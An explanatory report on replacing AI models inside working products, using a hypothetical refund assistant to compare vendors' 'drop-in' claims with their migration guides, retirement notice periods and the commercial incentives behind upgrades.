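# Commercial pressure to present new AI models as drop-in replacements, and how operators can test the claim

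## What it means to replace an AI model inside a working product

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. Most businesses that use one buy access from a vendor, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which trains the model and runs it on computers it controls. An operator builds a product on the model, such as a support desk or a tool that summarises contracts, and is responsible for what the product does. The operator's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), which sets the format of requests and replies.

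Vendors often release new models and withdraw old ones, partly to free computing capacity. Operators therefore have to replace the model in a working product repeatedly, which developers call migration. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which sets out a method for migrating business products, puts the cycle at roughly twelve months and names output quality, speed and cost as the main constraints on the choice of a successor. The code change can be as small as editing the one line that holds the model's name, but more may need to change depending on what the operator has built around the old model.

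### A refund assistant and its parts

An online kitchenware shop might use a model to answer customers. A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's software puts this message into a request, along with the model's name, the shop's standing instructions (the prompt) and a description of each outside function the model may call.

The model returns a tool call, a structured request to run an outside function, because it cannot open the order database or move money itself. This first call is for the order lookup, with the number 48213. The shop's code runs the lookup and sends the result back in a second request. The kettle cost $45 and the order is recent, so the model returns another tool call, for a refund of 45 with the reason code "damaged". The code checks the amount, pays the customer and sends a third request, and the model replies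 with a short apology.

This is an ordinary design. OpenAI's *a practical guide to building ai agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, such as updating a customer record, and gives a refund agent as an example. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, the guide also advises operators to have the software pass high-risk decisions, such as large refunds, to a person. Larger companies often have more steps. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes systems in which one query may go through safety checking, sorting, rewriting and formatting, each with its own call to a model. The operator of such a system has to recheck every step when the model changes.

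After a year of use, the shop has a good deal in place around the model.

| Part | In the refund assistant | Works only if the model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two pages of policy, with lines added after past mistakes, such as an instruction to refund the damaged item and not the whole order | applies those lines as the old model did |
| Code that reads replies | Expects one of five reason codes, and the amount as a plain number | keeps to the codes and the format |
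| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and fields for the lookup, the refund and the hand-over to staff | picks the right tool at the right moment and fills in the fields correctly |
| Cost and time limits | At most 10 cents and 8 seconds per complaint | writes about as much as before, about as fast |
| Human review rules | Staff approve every refund above $100 and every claim for a lost parcel, and look at one in fifty of the rest | makes the same kinds of mistake, about as often |

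The prompt is the part most closely fitted to one model. *AI Assurance* warns that a newer model may follow some instructions more strictly, apply safety limits more aggressively or interpret an ambiguous phrase differently. This also makes models harder to compare, because if a new model does badly with the shop's prompt, the fault may lie in the model or in the two pages of wording that the shop tuned to the old one. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* recommends, where possible, not judging a candidate on a prompt that does not suit it.

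### Model names and retirement dates

The model name in a request, called the model identifier, refers to either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot, such as `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07`, is a model version that has a fixed identifier and that the vendor says it will not change. An alias is a name that the vendor can point to a different snapshot at any time. For example, OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whichever model the company currently offers to paying ChatGPT users. OpenAI updated it on 7 October 2026, and recommends its GPT-6 models instead for production use.

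An operator cannot always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, though neither name carries a date. Anthropic keeps the model behind a snapshot fixed, but changes to the systems around it, such as safety filters and request routing, occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

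If the shop uses an alias, the vendor can change its model on any day, whereas a snapshot stays the same until the vendor withdraws that version. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be retired, and retirement is the date from which requests to it fail (OpenAI calls this "shutdown"). Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before retirement for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and less for specialised and preview versions, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons.

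Suppose the shop had built its assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic announced the model's retirement on 30 September 2026 and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. It retired the old model on 30 November, fourteen months after the date in the model's identifier. If the shop had missed the notice, its assistant would have started getting a "not found" error in place of every reply. Even operators who read the notices can be unsure what they cover. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer whose product ran on the dated snapshot of GPT-5 mini asked whether the undated name would keep working after the snapshot was shut down. OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both names, 11 December 2026.

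### A strict definition of a drop-in replacement

A new model is a drop-in replacement if the operator changes only the model's name and the product still meets every requirement it met before. Vendors use the phrase more loosely. Under the strict definition, whether a model qualifies depends on the product, so the same model may be a drop-in replacement in a tool that suggests headlines but not in the refund assistant. A model that does better after the shop rewrites its prompt may still be worth adopting, but the shop should plan for the rewrite and the testing it requires.

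Under this definition, a new model must meet the same requirements as the old one, but it can word its replies differently, since even the old model does not produce the same reply twice. The shop can accept different apologies as long as the refund stays within the price of the damaged goods and the bill stays within 10 cents. Where the shop can tolerate some failures, it can state the requirement as a rate, for instance that at least 98 in 100 complaints about late deliveries end correctly.

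A more serious difficulty is that the shop has probably written down only some of its requirements. Ordinary software has the same problem. In *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review of 97 studies, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) note that programs often come to depend on behaviour that the makers of a component never intended. The shop's weekly report might rely on the old model repeating the order number in its last sentence, and nobody would know until the new model left the number out and the report came out blank.

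Many developers seem to switch models without testing the replacement. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined changes to open-source applications after vendors had retired the models they used. Only 8% of those changes touched a prompt, 4.5% mentioned an evaluation or regression suite in the accompanying message, and 11% added a line of checking code. Some teams will have tested without recording it, so the true share that tested is probably higher, but changing the model's name was far more common than measuring the effect.

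### Interface compatibility and behavioural compatibility

Interface compatibility means the vendor's servers accept the operator's existing requests and the operator's existing code can read the replies. Behavioural compatibility means the new model does, in each case, what the operator relied on the old one to do. Electronics manufacturers often make a similar distinction between "pin-to-pin" and "drop-in" parts, because two chips can have the same pins and fit the same socket but differ in their electrical or thermal properties.

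Vendors describe the interface in detail. Anthropic's *API versions* states that the company preserves existing input and output parameters within any one version of its API, though it may add optional inputs and new output values. OpenAI's *API Overview* similarly allows replies to gain new fields or present existing ones in a different order. Programmers can write code that tolerates all of these changes. When a new model does break the interface, the failure is usually obvious. For example, Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any request that sets "temperature", a control on how much replies vary, to anything but its default value. An operator that had changed this setting would get an error from its first test request.

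The same OpenAI page offers much less assurance about behaviour: "Model prompting behavior between snapshots is subject to change." OpenAI advises using a fixed snapshot and running evals, which are tests of the model on the operator's own application.

If the shop asks for a certain format in its prompt, keeping to that format is a matter of the model's behaviour, and the API's rules do not cover it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped some outputs in an extra layer of descriptive data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task. They tested by hand in Claude's web interface, with three to five runs per prompt, so the trial indicates what can go wrong but not how often. In the refund assistant, an extra layer like that could prevent the shop's code from finding the amount, even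 in a valid reply.

### Why ordinary software is easier to specify

Ordinary software also changes its behaviour behind a stable interface. Chen and colleagues report a count of 1,519 breaking changes in npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, of which 1,034, or 68%, were behavioural, meaning that the call looked the same but did something different. Even an improvement can require changes to a program built around the old results. When the developers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, changed one default setting, the accuracy of a classifier that relied on it rose from 0.05 to 0.82.

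In ordinary software, programmers can say in advance what a component will do. The shop's refund function, for example, adds up the prices of the returned items, subtracts any discount and rounds to the nearest cent. That description covers every order, and the function always gives the same answer for the same order, so a few dozen well-chosen tests will show with fair confidence whether a rewritten version is equivalent. But Chen and colleagues found that catching behavioural breaks depends on tests that most projects lack.

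No such sentence exists for the model that reads the complaints. Customers can report a cracked kettle sarcastically, in two languages, or in the middle of a question about something else, so no set of tests comes close to covering the inputs. The output also varies from run to run, so one correct reply proves little. For this reason, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put each test question to each model 50 times. The vendor also supplies no behavioural specification to test against, as Chishti and colleagues point out. The closest thing to one is the shop's own prompt. *AI Assurance* treats such instructions as a behavioural specification, but they are written in everyday language, and a new model may interpret them differently.

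### Trust fitted to the old model

The review rules, in the last row of the table, depend on what the staff have learned from watching the assistant work. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that researchers still use for AI systems, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities and leads to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. Distrust falls short of the system's abilities and leads people to reject useful help, as some paper mill workers did with automated controllers.

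Lee and See also use the term functional specificity for trust that follows the abilities of particular parts of a system rather than only the whole. For the shop, calibrated trust means relying on the assistant as much as its reliability on each kind of complaint warrants. Its staff have learned that the old model handles broken goods well and lost parcels badly, so they read every lost-parcel claim and few of the others. This was sensible with the old model, but the shop needs evidence of the new model's performance to know whether it still is.

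### Better on average and still not a drop-in replacement

A regression, which researchers also call a negative flip, is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one does not. In a hypothetical test that ignores variation between runs, the shop replays 1,000 old complaints, for which staff have recorded the right outcome, through both models. The old model gets 900 right and the new one gets 930. The new model corrects 50 of the old model's 100 failures but introduces 20 regressions among the 900 cases the old model got right.

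With g gains and r regressions in N cases, the aggregate score changes by (g − r)/N, here (50 − 20)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. The same change could come from 30 gains and no regressions, or from 100 gains and 70 regressions, so the shop cannot tell from the score alone how many regressions there were.

Real upgrades can improve results on some prompts and worsen them on others. When Xu and Wu changed only the model identifier, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of instruction following rose by 1.9 points, but the success rate fell reliably on 8.3% of the prompts and rose reliably on 11.3%. They deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, so these percentages are probably higher than a shop would see on routine complaints.

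The shop needs to know which 20 cases went wrong. Suppose that in 15 of them, the customer had ordered several items, one arrived broken, and the message complained about "the order". The old model refunded only the broken item. The new one refunds everything, overpaying by $60 on average, or $900 in total. The 50 gains each save about $6 of staff time, or $300 in total. Although the new model has the better score, it costs the shop $600 more per thousand complaints. It also breaks the requirement that a refund not exceed the price of the damaged goods, which the old model met throughout the sample.

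The review rules would hardly help. All 15 refunds are below $100 and none concerns a lost parcel, so a reviewer could see them only through the one-in-fifty sample, which would include fewer than one of them on average.

If the 20 regressions had been complaints that the new model passed to staff unnecessarily, they might not have violated any of the shop's requirements, and the model could still have counted as a drop-in replacement. Adding a line to the prompt may fix the overpayments, but the shop would then have to rerun all 1,000 complaints because the new line could change the outcome of others.

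## What vendors promise about upgrades and what their migration guides say

Vendors usually describe a new model in at least two documents. The launch announcement reports test scores, prices and praise from early customers. The migration guide lists what developers should change and check if their products already run on an older model. For several models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between September 2025 and November 2026, the two documents give different impressions of how much work an upgrade takes.

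### An unqualified promise for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic made the broadest promise in these documents in September 2025, when it announced Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recommended upgrading "for all uses" and called the model "a drop-in replacement that provides much improved performance for the same price". The promise covered Anthropic's chat apps, its API and its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic did not name the model that Sonnet 4.5 would replace, though it compared the price to Sonnet 4's.

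Anthropic also acknowledged in the announcement that the model's classifiers, which are filters that look for dangerous requests and replies, might sometimes flag normal content. Users could then continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, so the old model would still answer some requests that its replacement would not.

The notes on test methods matter more to an operator. τ²-bench tests the model as a customer-service agent, much like the shop's refund assistant. For the airline and telecom parts, Anthropic added text to the agent's instructions to address known failures of the model under the standard prompt. For SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, it added an instruction to use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times.

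Anthropic disclosed both additions but gave no scores without them. Adapting a prompt to a model is a reasonable way to find out what the model can do, but an operator who changed only the model's name would have kept a prompt that nobody had adapted to Sonnet 4.5. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the model was a drop-in replacement.

### Anthropic's guides for Opus 5 and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It was the company's fourth Claude 5 model in less than two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, promised greatly improved performance for the same cost as the previous model, Opus 4.8, and quoted a customer who called Opus 5 a "strict upgrade" for open-ended analysis. The post does not use the phrase "drop-in".

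In the migration guide, Anthropic calls Opus 5 a "drop-in upgrade" for Opus 4.8, then in the next sentence reports two breaking changes, which can make working code fail. It also says that Opus 5 lacks web fetch, which lets a model retrieve web pages, and Priority Tier, a level of service that customers commit to in advance. Anthropic left all four out of the launch post.

The two documents also differ on cost. Vendors charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and Opus 5 has the same price per token as Opus 4.8. But unless the operator turns off "thinking", Opus 5 produces working text before it answers. Opus 4.8 did not do this by default, and Anthropic charges for that text too. The same request can therefore cost more, though it can also cost less. One customer in the launch post reported similar results with 26% fewer tokens when comparing Opus 5 at lower settings with Opus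 4.8 at its highest.

The customer who called Opus 5 a strict upgrade also found its answers more concise, but Anthropic tells developers that Opus 5 gives longer answers by default than Opus 4.8. Both may be right about different kinds of work. Anthropic advises developers to specify the length they want. It also advises them to delete old instructions that tell the model to double-check its work, because Opus 5 already does so and the instructions make it check too much. Anthropic describes these edits as optional, but an operator that needs them to keep its product working as before does not have a drop-in replacement in the strict sense.

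According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 became the first model in Anthropic's most capable class to go on general release on 9 June 2026. In its guide, Anthropic calls the move from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 "mostly drop-in", noting that both models use the same API and tool-calling patterns. But the move doubles the price per token, makes thinking compulsory and adds classifiers that can refuse a request. Anthropic also requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5, so organisations whose agreements with Anthropic forbid any retention cannot use it.

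Anthropic lists similar changes for the move from Opus 5 to Fable 5 but does not call it "mostly drop-in". An operator therefore cannot tell from that phrase how much work a migration will involve.

Anthropic has since updated Fable twice, releasing Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 in November. On its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company presents the model as its most capable for technical work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the move from Fable 5.1 as "mostly drop-in" and says three sentences later that "Four changes can break your code."

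All four depend on how the operator has built its product. The refund assistant might not run into any of them if it only adds to conversations, never moves a conversation back to the old model and doesn't use the two special tools. Anthropic also lists three changes in behaviour and gives a ten-item checklist that starts with changing the model's name and ends with reviewing old prompts.

Anthropic does not use the phrase "drop-in replacement" for the move from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, and it lists nine differences. One is easy to overlook because it causes no error. If a request does not specify an effort level, which controls how deeply the model thinks, it runs one level higher on Fable 5.2. Anthropic warns that "the change shows up only as different cost, latency, and results".

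### OpenAI's guides for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it told customers that the model often produced better output with fewer tokens and fewer retries. But in its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI warns that the model is "not a drop-in replacement" for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and asks developers to tune their products for it as they would for a new family of models. All the API features of GPT-5.4 carried over, so the warning mainly concerns behaviour and prompts. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 interprets instructions literally and is concise and direct by default, so a customer-facing product may need explicit instructions about warmth.

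OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers to start from the shortest prompt that still meets the product's requirements, then adjust it against representative examples. According to OpenAI, older prompts often spell out every step because earlier models needed more help, and with GPT-5.5 the extra detail can lead to mechanical answers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog entry also titled *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, found it interesting that the company recommended starting from scratch instead of trusting existing prompts.

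Following this advice would be risky for the shop without good tests. If the shop removes the prompt lines that staff added after past mistakes, it needs a test for each mistake to check whether the new model still makes it.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave different advice. It published one guide for human developers and another for coding agents, which are AI systems that edit a customer's code on request. The core principle of the agents' guide, *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol*, is "Do not perform a blind model-string replacement" (the model string is the model's name in the code). OpenAI tells the agent to preserve the behaviour, speed, cost, tool use and output format of each place where the software calls a model. These requirements are close to the strict definition of a drop-in replacement.

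The agents' guide also gives steps for comparing the models. The agent runs the old model with its old prompt and settings, then the new model with the same prompt and level of reasoning. Next it tries one level lower, and then the smallest change that fixes a measured failure. Because the second run changes only the model, the operator can see which differences the model causes. An operator that starts with a new prompt, as OpenAI advised for GPT-5.5, changes two things at once and cannot separate their effects. OpenAI also tells the agent never to call a migration complete just because the model strings have changed.

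The guide for human developers, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, is milder. It recommends testing both the current reasoning setting and the one below it, and trimming a working prompt one group of instructions at a time. In a sample of OpenAI's own tests of coding agents, shorter standing instructions raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these figures directional and asks developers to check them on their own tasks.

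Two of the warnings for agents are missing from the human guide:

- Products that call tools through Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, are incompatible with GPT-5.6's default reasoning setting. Human developers read only that they should use the newer Responses API for tools.
- Some prompts may lose the discount for repeated text, known as caching, even if the repeated part stays the same. Human developers read that they can keep using automatic caching without changing their code, and that they should track what it costs.

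Both guides are public. OpenAI also offers to have its coding agent, Codex, do the migration, and a developer who accepts should benefit from the stricter rules without reading them.

OpenAI's guide to its newest model family, *Using GPT-6*, does not claim that the models are drop-in replacements. It lists seven points to check when changing the model name and strongly recommends auditing any instruction files the model can read, because GPT-6 Astra, the family's most capable model, can be more sensitive to them.

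The same guide presents Astra's tendency to ask questions as both a strength and a problem. In the introduction, OpenAI praises the model for asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. Later, OpenAI warns that Astra may stop to ask when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. In the refund assistant, an extra question might prevent a wrong refund or merely delay a simple one.

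### Three explanations for the gap

| Model and launch | Vendor | What the vendor promised | What it told customers to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Anthropic | "Drop-in replacement", recommended for all uses | Filters may flag normal content |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | OpenAI | Better output with fewer tokens and retries | "Not a drop-in replacement"; start from a fresh prompt |
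| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic | "Mostly drop-in" from Opus 4.8 | Double the price, compulsory thinking, possible refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | OpenAI | Higher quality and efficiency | No "blind" replacement of the model's name |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Anthropic | Better performance at the same cost; "drop-in upgrade" | Two breaking changes, longer answers, possibly more tokens |
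| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Its most intelligent model yet; no drop-in claim | More questions to users; tool calls need the newer API |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic | "Mostly drop-in" from Fable 5.1 | Four changes that can break code |

One possible explanation is that the marketing misleads customers. The Sonnet 4.5 announcement is the strongest evidence for this, because Anthropic could not know every customer's requirements and so could not have established that the model was a drop-in replacement for all uses. Anthropic's statements about price could also lead customers to expect an unchanged bill. It introduced Opus 4.8 "for the same price", and then Opus 5 for the same cost, but an operator can pay more per request even when the price per token stays the same.

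Other evidence counts against this explanation. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In the launch post for Opus 5, it also described the stronger restrictions on some cybersecurity work. The technical guide for that model has the words "drop-in upgrade" right beside the exceptions, which would be an odd place for a misleading claim.

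Alternatively, "drop-in" may refer only to interface compatibility. This reading fits Anthropic's guides fairly well, because the company follows the phrase with a list of API features that stay the same. Even in this sense the phrase is approximate, since Opus 5 has breaking changes that can make an operator's code fail. The reading does not fit the Sonnet 4.5 announcement, where Anthropic extended the promise to people who use its chat apps and have no code of their own.

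OpenAI also uses "drop-in replacement" to cover more than API features, since it denied that GPT-5.5 was one even though those features had carried over. The difference between the vendors' wording may only mean that OpenAI applies a stricter definition, so customers could be wrong to conclude from it that Opus 5 was easier to adopt than GPT-5.5.

The documents best support a third explanation, that vendors tell different readers different things. A manager who reads only the launch post for Opus 5 learns about its scores, price and safeguards, while a developer who reads the guide learns that existing code may fail and answers may get longer. With GPT-5.6, even human developers and coding agents receive different warnings. Vendors need not intend to deceive anyone, since the documents serve different purposes and the guides are public. But a company can underestimate the work of upgrading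 if the person who approves it has read only the announcement.

Vendors revise their guides without dating the changes, which weakens the comparison. Anthropic's guide for Opus 5 refers to a tool version dated 1 August 2026, after the launch, so early customers may have seen a shorter list of warnings. The timing is clearer for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-5.5*, lists a default snapshot dated 23 April 2026, and Willison quoted the "not a drop-in replacement" warning two days later.

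Both vendors deserve credit for their candid guides. OpenAI told developers almost immediately not to expect GPT-5.5 to be a drop-in replacement. Anthropic lists unflattering habits of its models and supplies corrected code for breaking changes. But the guides rarely include figures for how much a behaviour has changed. For example, Anthropic tells developers that Opus 5 delegates work to other agents more readily than earlier models, but not how much more readily. It advises them to choose the effort level by running new tests on their own evals.

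## Why vendors want upgrades to look easy

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained publicly why they retire old models. Their reasons for describing upgrades as easy are less well documented, so outsiders have to infer most of them from how the companies make money and how their customers behave.

### The cost of keeping old models running

To answer requests promptly, a vendor has to keep a model loaded on specialised chips (GPUs), even if few customers still use it. These chips are scarce, and while they hold an old model they cannot run a new one. Anthropic says it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". In a post about Claude Opus 3, Anthropic wrote that it would ideally keep every model available indefinitely, but that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

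In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models that still accepted requests, two of them already deprecated. It had retired seven others since February. If every model cost the same to keep running, bringing those seven back would raise the total cost by almost 40%. Models differ in size and traffic, so this is only a rough indication.

OpenAI gives other reasons for withdrawing models. *Deprecation notice*, a post on its forum, reproduces an April 2026 email in which the company told customers it was doing so "to improve reliability and simplify model selection". For an earlier group of models, it cited declining usage. But chips matter to OpenAI too. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, on why only Pro subscribers could use GPT-4.5: "it costs a lot of GPUs". OpenAI also tells API customers that some of them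 may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. This suggests that the obstacle to keeping a model available is often financial rather than technical.

A vendor could retire models for all these reasons and still be frank about the work of replacing them. But it can reuse the old model's chips sooner if customers leave early, and they are more likely to leave early if they expect switching to take little work.

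### Rival launches and quick adoption

Some of the best evidence on how customers move between models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use there around three model launches in early 2025. Each time, use of the new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to December 2025 and added customer records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It found that the most-used model usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten leading models in December accounted for about 60% of use on OpenRouter, and none had existed in February.

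Some of the authors had ties to companies in this market. Fradkin was then at Amazon, which had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and two others were at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The authors warn that startups and programmers are overrepresented on OpenRouter, so its market shares do not represent the whole industry.

If a lead lasts only a few months, a vendor has good reason to want customers on its new model before a rival releases a better one. Competition also affects release timing. ITPro reported that Altman issued a "code red" to push through GPT-5.2 after Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025.

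Pricing gives vendors another reason to want customers to upgrade. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run themselves, mostly keep their launch price while they are on sale. Their successors often start at a similar price. Meanwhile, the lowest price of a model about as capable as the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of roughly 1,000 in two years, so an old model at its original price becomes steadily worse value. The vendor can cut that price, or it can protect its income per token by moving the customer to a better model at the same price.

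*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets the industry's pricing as a sign that vendors are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. But quick adoption does not always bring in more money. If the refund assistant moves to a model with the same price and uses the same number of tokens, the vendor earns the same as before. It earns more only if the new model costs more, produces more text or leads the shop to use it for other work.

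### The risk that customers will compare rivals

Most of the work in testing a new model is collecting cases and deciding what counts as a correct answer. Once an operator has done this for its vendor's new model, it can try a competitor's model on the same cases with little extra work. If it only changes the model's name, it never makes the comparison. Vendors therefore have an incentive to make upgrades easy, and to describe them as easy even when they are not.

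AI Tool Briefing's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Dies June 27* (2026), an anonymous trade blog post, recommends keeping a second vendor ready so that the next model retirement is a purchasing decision instead of an emergency.

Most customers seem to stay with their vendor. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 150 technical leaders, conducted for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. According to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, 11% of teams had changed vendor in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo has a financial interest in these results because it has invested substantially in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025), the market leader in the survey.

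However, the data from OpenRouter support the same conclusion. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of competing models. Demirer and colleagues found that Sonnet models generally took most of their demand from earlier Sonnets. They also found that about half of firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, up from a quarter two years earlier. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their traffic to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that the firms were experimenting.

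In Menlo's survey, OpenAI's market share fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, even though few customers switched vendors. This was possible because the market was growing so quickly. Spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months, so a vendor could keep nearly all its customers and still lose share if new projects went elsewhere. Existing customers are the more secure part of the business, and a difficult upgrade gives them a reason to consider other vendors.

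MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports that researchers were surprised how often OpenRouter users stay with older models, even though switching there is very simple. It suggests that experiments may be expensive, that users may have built their applications around one model, or that different models may suit different uses. If either of the first two explanations is right, changing models involves much more than editing one line.

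The idea that vendors want to discourage comparisons is still an inference from their incentives, and their own advice is some evidence against it. OpenAI tells customers to run representative requests through both the old and the new model before switching, and Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before a retirement date. Neither company suggests including a competitor's model, but customers could easily add one to the recommended tests.

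### How retirement forces the upgrade

A vendor cannot easily persuade customers like the 23% in Menlo's survey who changed nothing all year, but retiring a model forces them to move. After the retirement date, an operator must switch models, though it can choose the replacement. It can no longer run the old model beside the new one, so it can compare the new model's answers only with those it saved from the old one.

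The table measures each model's lifetime from the date of its snapshot to its retirement, using the vendors' own lists.

| Model | Vendor | Retirement date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | OpenAI | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 184 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
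| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 92 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 22 January 2027 | 15 months | 60 days |

Anthropic used to give more warning than it promised. It announced the retirements of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months ahead, but its six announcements since December 2025 have each given 60 to 62 days, almost exactly the minimum. It also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release. An operator that adopted Fable 5.2 at launch knew the model would not be retired before 9 November 2027.

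OpenAI promises longer notice for most models, though specialised variants may get only three months and previews as little as two weeks. But on 14 October 2026, it announced that the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including the mini models, would shut down on 14 January, giving three months' notice instead of the promised minimum of six. In its list of shutdowns, OpenAI does not cite safety or compliance reasons, which would have justified the shorter notice.

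Operators that reach a model through another company may have less time to switch models. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of its programming assistant, Copilot, 25 days to stop using the model, although OpenAI's own API would offer it for another seven months. GitHub suggested GPT-5.5 instead, which OpenAI had told developers not to treat as a drop-in replacement even for GPT-5.4.

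### OpenAI's shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced one of its largest rounds of model retirements. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted eleven standard models and six fine-tuned ones. They included versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and several reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini. Four days after the 23 October deadline, Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had switched off the old versions of GPT-4 and o1.

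OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that by August the company was recommending just four models to replace the eleven standard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was the recommended replacement for both GPT-4 and o1. An operator moving from o1 already had a product built around reasoning, but one moving from GPT-4 would be adopting a reasoning model for the first time.

The history of o3-mini shows that operators could gain little by upgrading early. When OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's Ted Sanders on whether the company would withdraw o3-mini. Sanders thought o4-mini was much better but conceded that any upgrade would make results worse on some prompts, especially those developers had tuned to the old model's quirks. He said OpenAI generally preferred to "not force them to swap models every few months". Eighteen months later, OpenAI shut down both models on the same day.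 Developers who had upgraded promptly therefore had to migrate twice, once more than those who had stayed on o3-mini.

Customers who had fine-tuned a vendor's model, meaning they had trained it further on their own examples, lost more. Suppose the shop had trained GPT-4.1 nano on 2,000 past complaints so that it always used the right reason code. After 23 October, the shop would still have the complaints but could no longer use the trained model, because OpenAI withdrew the fine-tuned versions along with the base model.

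OpenAI's wording made this easy to miss. Digital Matters found that the company's list still contained a 2023 assurance that an earlier retirement would not affect customers' fine-tuned models. OpenAI later promised that such models would run until it "deprecated" the base model. By OpenAI's definition, it had done so in April, yet the fine-tuned models still worked in October.

Retraining was not an easy alternative either, because OpenAI was closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May, and inactive ones in July. OpenAI then set 6 January 2027 as the last day for everyone else, but later moved it up to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

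In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one customer asked whether the money spent on training would be wasted and wrote that only GPT-4.1 models were available for ordinary fine-tuning. If that was still true in October, a company that retrained on GPT-4.1 mini the day after the shutdown could have used the retrained model for less than twelve weeks, because the base model was due to be retired on 14 January.

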